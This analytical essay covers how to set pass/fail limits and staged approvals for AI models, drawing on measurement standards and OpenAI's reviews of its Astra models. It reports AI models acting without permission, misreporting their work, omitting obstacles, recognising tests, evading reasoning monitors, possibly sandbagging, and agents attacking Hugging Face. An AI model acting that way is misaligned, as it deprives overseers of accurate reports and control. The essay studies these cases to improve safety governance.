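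A wider guard band lets through fewer bad samples but rejects more good ones. ISO/IEC (2012), in its edition of JCGM 106, calls the first error the consumer's risk and the second the producer's risk. The guard band can also go on the other side of the limit. An inspector might fine factories only for readings above 10.82, so that hardly any innocent ones are fined. Readings between 9.18 and 10.82 would then justify neither a certificate nor a fine.

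The method rests on two assumptions that are hard to satisfy for AI models. OIML's guide assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant systematic error it knows of. Weak elicitation causes a systematic error, and evaluators usually don't know how large it is. According to ISO/IEC, the procedures also apply only to a single quantity with an essentially unique true value. The amount of mercury in a bottle of water has such a value, but a model's success rate depends on its prompts, its tools and the number of attempts it gets. An evaluator who wants to use a guard band must therefore specify those conditions and then estimate how much a determined user could raise the success rate.

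### A test with three verdicts

A hypothetical rule allows a model to carry out no more than 1% of a defined set of harmful requests. Evaluators draw 1,000 requests at random, and the model carries out four. The observed rate is 0.4%, and the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 0.9%, so the model passes.

Now suppose that weak elicitation could have hidden up to half of the failures. The true rate could then be twice what the test measures, so the upper bound becomes about 1.8% and the model no longer passes. The verdict should be "not shown" rather than "failed", because the evidence is still compatible with a rate of 0.4%.

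An evaluator can write the whole rule down before the test. The model passes if the upper bound is below 1%, fails if the 95% lower bound is above 1%, and otherwise gets "not shown".

| Failures in 1,000 trials | Verdict if the test finds every failure | Verdict if it may miss up to half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Pass | Pass |
| 2 to 4 | Pass | Not shown |
| 5 to 15 | Not shown | Not shown |
| 16 or more | Fail | Fail |

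Allowing for weak elicitation reduces the number of failures that a passing model may have from four to one. It leaves the number needed to fail a model at 16, because a test that misses failures can't have exaggerated them. (The safety margins in the EU's Code of Practice have the same purpose.)

More trials can sometimes turn "not shown" into a pass. If the evaluators ran 14,000 trials and saw 56 failures, the observed rate would still be 0.4%, but its upper bound would be 0.5%. Doubling that gives 1%, which just meets the threshold. However, if the test could miss two-thirds of failures, an observed 0.4% could mean a true rate of 1.2%, and no number of trials at that observed rate would be enough. The evaluators would have to improve the elicitation instead.

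### Who bears the burden of proof

The consequences of failing to show that a model is safe depend on who has the burden of proof. When a developer needs a certificate to release a model, the burden is on the developer, and a model that hasn't been shown to be safe stays in the laboratory. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would have to persuade a court that a model posed an imminent danger, so a model that hadn't been shown to be safe could stay in use. The same four failures could therefore keep a model off the market under one law but not under another.

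OpenAI adopted a small rule of this kind in August 2026. When its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, even if they are still unsure whether the breach is real.

The burden of proof should usually fall on the developer, who knows the model best, can pay for more tests and profits from the release. The developer will then sometimes have to hold back a model that is safe and useful. A third verdict, besides pass and fail, makes this easier to avoid because it separates models with a known defect from models that need better evidence. If a model needs better evidence, the developer can run more trials, improve the elicitation or ask for permission to release it to fewer people.

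### Approval in stages

A regulator can approve a system for limited use and widen the approval as safe experience accumulates. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) studied this practice for self-driving cars in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), they consider this "confidence bootstrapping" inevitable, because any claim of very high safety before deployment has a non-negligible chance of being wrong. They offer a method based on conservative Bayesian inference for limiting the risk while experience accumulates.

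A simplified, invented calculation shows how early experience helps. An assessor is 90% sure that a system has no dangerous faults, and has no idea how often it would fail if it did. Suppose a faulty system fails with probability p at each use. After n uses without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in the next m uses is

0.1(1 − p)ⁿ[1 − (1 − p)ᵐ] / [0.9 + 0.1(1 − p)ⁿ].

The assessor doesn't know p, so she uses whichever value makes the result largest. That value is somewhere in the middle, because a system with a very high p would probably have failed already, and one with a very low p would probably be safe in the next stage too.

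| Size of the next stage | Worst-case chance of a failure in it |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the safe uses so far | 0.4% |
| Equal to the safe uses so far | 2.6% |
| Ten times the safe uses so far | 7.3% |

The first stage has no earlier record, and the worst-case chance of a failure there is the full 10%. The company should therefore keep the first stage small and make sure a failure in it would do little damage.

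The calculation assumes that later uses resemble earlier ones. A company's employees are unlikely to make the requests that criminals will make, so a clean record among employees is weak support for a public release. The record is also weaker evidence once the model has been updated. Strigini and others have since examined how far safe driving before a change supports claims about the changed vehicle, in papers that *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites.

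Waiting for accidents is a slow way to learn whether a safety case is wrong. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, asks companies to track safety performance indicators, which are measurements that have thresholds and are tied to particular claims in the safety case. If free flow in the infusion pump began ten times as often as the manufacturer assumed, a hospital would see about 20 cases in 1,000 infusions instead of two, but free flow would still seriously injure a patient in only about one in 2.5 million infusions. The manufacturer could therefore discover its mistake within weeks, probably before anyone was badly hurt.

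One useful indicator for an AI model is how often it tries to exceed its permissions, including the attempts that safeguards stop. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, wants OpenAI to record a misalignment incident as soon as the model makes an attempt, even if something prevents it from succeeding. A company that counts only successful breaches might see none for months while attempts rise.

Engineers call a safety case dynamic if they link it to live data of this kind. When an indicator crosses its threshold, they mark the dependent claims as unsupported and reconsider the approval. An approval can also have an expiry date, after which the company must make its case again. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says that OpenAI has committed, under EU rules, to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise a report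 if further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration raises the risk. Six months may be too long for a company that replaces its flagship model more often than that.

Withdrawing an AI system has to be technically as well as legally possible. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. No developer can stop the output of a model that people have downloaded.

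### When the first failure is irreversible

Approval in stages limits the damage by stopping the rollout after an early failure, but it does not prevent that failure. In the invented calculation, the chance that the system is faulty is still 10%, however slowly the company proceeds. If a fault would cost a few customers £100 each, the company can find it, compensate them and repair the system. But stopping the rollout would come too late if the first failure started an epidemic or let a model permanently escape its developer's control.

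A small first stage helps only if limiting the number of uses limits the harm. It does for car crashes, because one car can hit only a limited number of people. But one person who gets a model's help to make a biological weapon could kill thousands, however few people have access to the model. Limiting customer access also wouldn't have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they did so during an internal evaluation.

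A clean early record is also less reassuring if the model might behave well until it has more access. For dangers like these, the developer needs a convincing argument before the first exposure, and later monitoring can supplement that argument but not replace it.

### OpenAI's stage reviews and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI reviews a model's safety before employees use it and again before public release, and the protections these reviews cover change from stage to stage. OpenAI explained on 18 November 2026 that it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's aims. Once employees use the model, the model can reach the wider internet, the company's code and its internal messages, and OpenAI depends more on the model's good behaviour and on controls around it.

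In each review, the reviewers assess whether the combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". This is a sensible question, because a safeguard that is good enough for a weak model in a sealed laboratory may be inadequate for a strong one with internet access. Answering it takes judgement, and OpenAI gives no number for "sufficient" there. OpenAI also says that its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the determinations and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

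OpenAI had already shown that it would block a release when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. It had planned to release the model in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had regressed from GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these areas (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Neither Rai's article nor the interview excerpts in thezvi include a score, pass mark or margin.

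The decision is a good example of a bar, because OpenAI needed only to find that the model was worse in ways that mattered, not to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Sam Altman described the decision as being in the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. OpenAI therefore had commercial as well as safety reasons to hold the model back, so the episode is weaker evidence of what it would do if a dangerous model were also very popular.

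On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's report on the model, which describes it as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, showed more signs of recognising tests, and was better in some tests at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

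OpenAI blocked GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work, then released GPT-6.2, which was worse than GPT-6 Astra in one aspect of that reporting. GPT-6.2 may well be far more honest than GPT-6.1 was, but without a published limit, outsiders can't tell whether it met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed or whether OpenAI weighed the evidence differently the second time.

### Fixed rules and case-by-case judgement

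Supporters of fixed rules want a company to commit before it knows the result and before money depends on it. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific safeguards at each one, and being prepared to pause if those safeguards are not in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a feature that company policies share, but Stelling and colleagues found that almost none of the policies specify what level of ability would cause a halt.

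Fixed rules also make companies comparable. OpenAI complains that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply similar standards. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that the company has argued that international standards could supply shared definitions of good evidence and agreed baselines for safeguards. Outsiders can also check a fixed rule more easily. An inspector with the threshold and the test records can confirm that a model scored below it, but can hardly confirm that a committee weighed everything properly. This matters more as laws base reporting duties on companies' frameworks, a trend that *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes.

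The first argument for judgement is that developers can game fixed rules. In the invented test, a developer whose model failed five times could try a slightly weaker set of prompts and get four failures. Rules also go out of date. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is rewriting its framework as its models approach or cross thresholds that mostly date from 2023. Perplexity limits could go out of date in the same way if new training methods made a given score more dangerous.

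The most serious objection to thresholds is that they can give false assurance, because a model can meet every written limit and still be unfit for release. The Preparedness Framework's capability thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement. They don't cover honesty with users or staying within a task's permitted scope, so people had to use their judgement to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

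That example supports using judgement to block a model, but not to release one that has failed. A company could adopt written limits that its managers cannot waive, while still allowing managers to refuse a model that meets every limit. The company would then remain bound by its limits where commercial pressure is strongest, and managers could still stop a release because of an unforeseen problem. However, a badly written limit would sometimes block a safe model, so the company would also need a procedure for correcting limits.

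### Who sets, measures and moves the limit

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, its leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of its board oversees the process. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* stresses that management makes the final decision.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lets the company relax its requirements in response to a rival's release only if the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. These conditions usefully limit OpenAI's power to move a threshold, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. A company can also remove a commitment altogether, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its promise to pause.

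The result of an evaluation can depend on who runs it. GPT-6.2 Astra performed slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own high-level biological tests. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, and another, SecureBio, found some improvements and some regressions. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and deliberately underperformed. Anyone who based a decision on only one of these evaluations would have missed the disagreement.

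The four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November will have access to some of the resources its own researchers use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists unreleased model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems among these resources. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

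Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases approves the research teams' members and chooses which staff they may interview. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) The terms also differ between assessors, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though thezvi notes that Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to attest. These assessors could expose a false claim, but they would be better able to find one that OpenAI had not thought to investigate if they chose their own questions and interviewees.

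Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It could stop each company from setting its own limits, but companies that fund and staff it might still agree on limits that suit them all. Legislatures and regulators have a better claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, as ministers did for Canvey Island. Technical bodies can decide how to measure that risk.

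Anyone who can change a limit should have to do so before seeing the results it will be applied to. Measurement laboratories already define the decision rule separately from the reading. An AI company could publish each change with its reasons and apply a looser limit only to models it has not yet tested. If new evidence showed that the old limit was too lax, the company could tighten it at once, because waiting would leave people exposed to a known danger.
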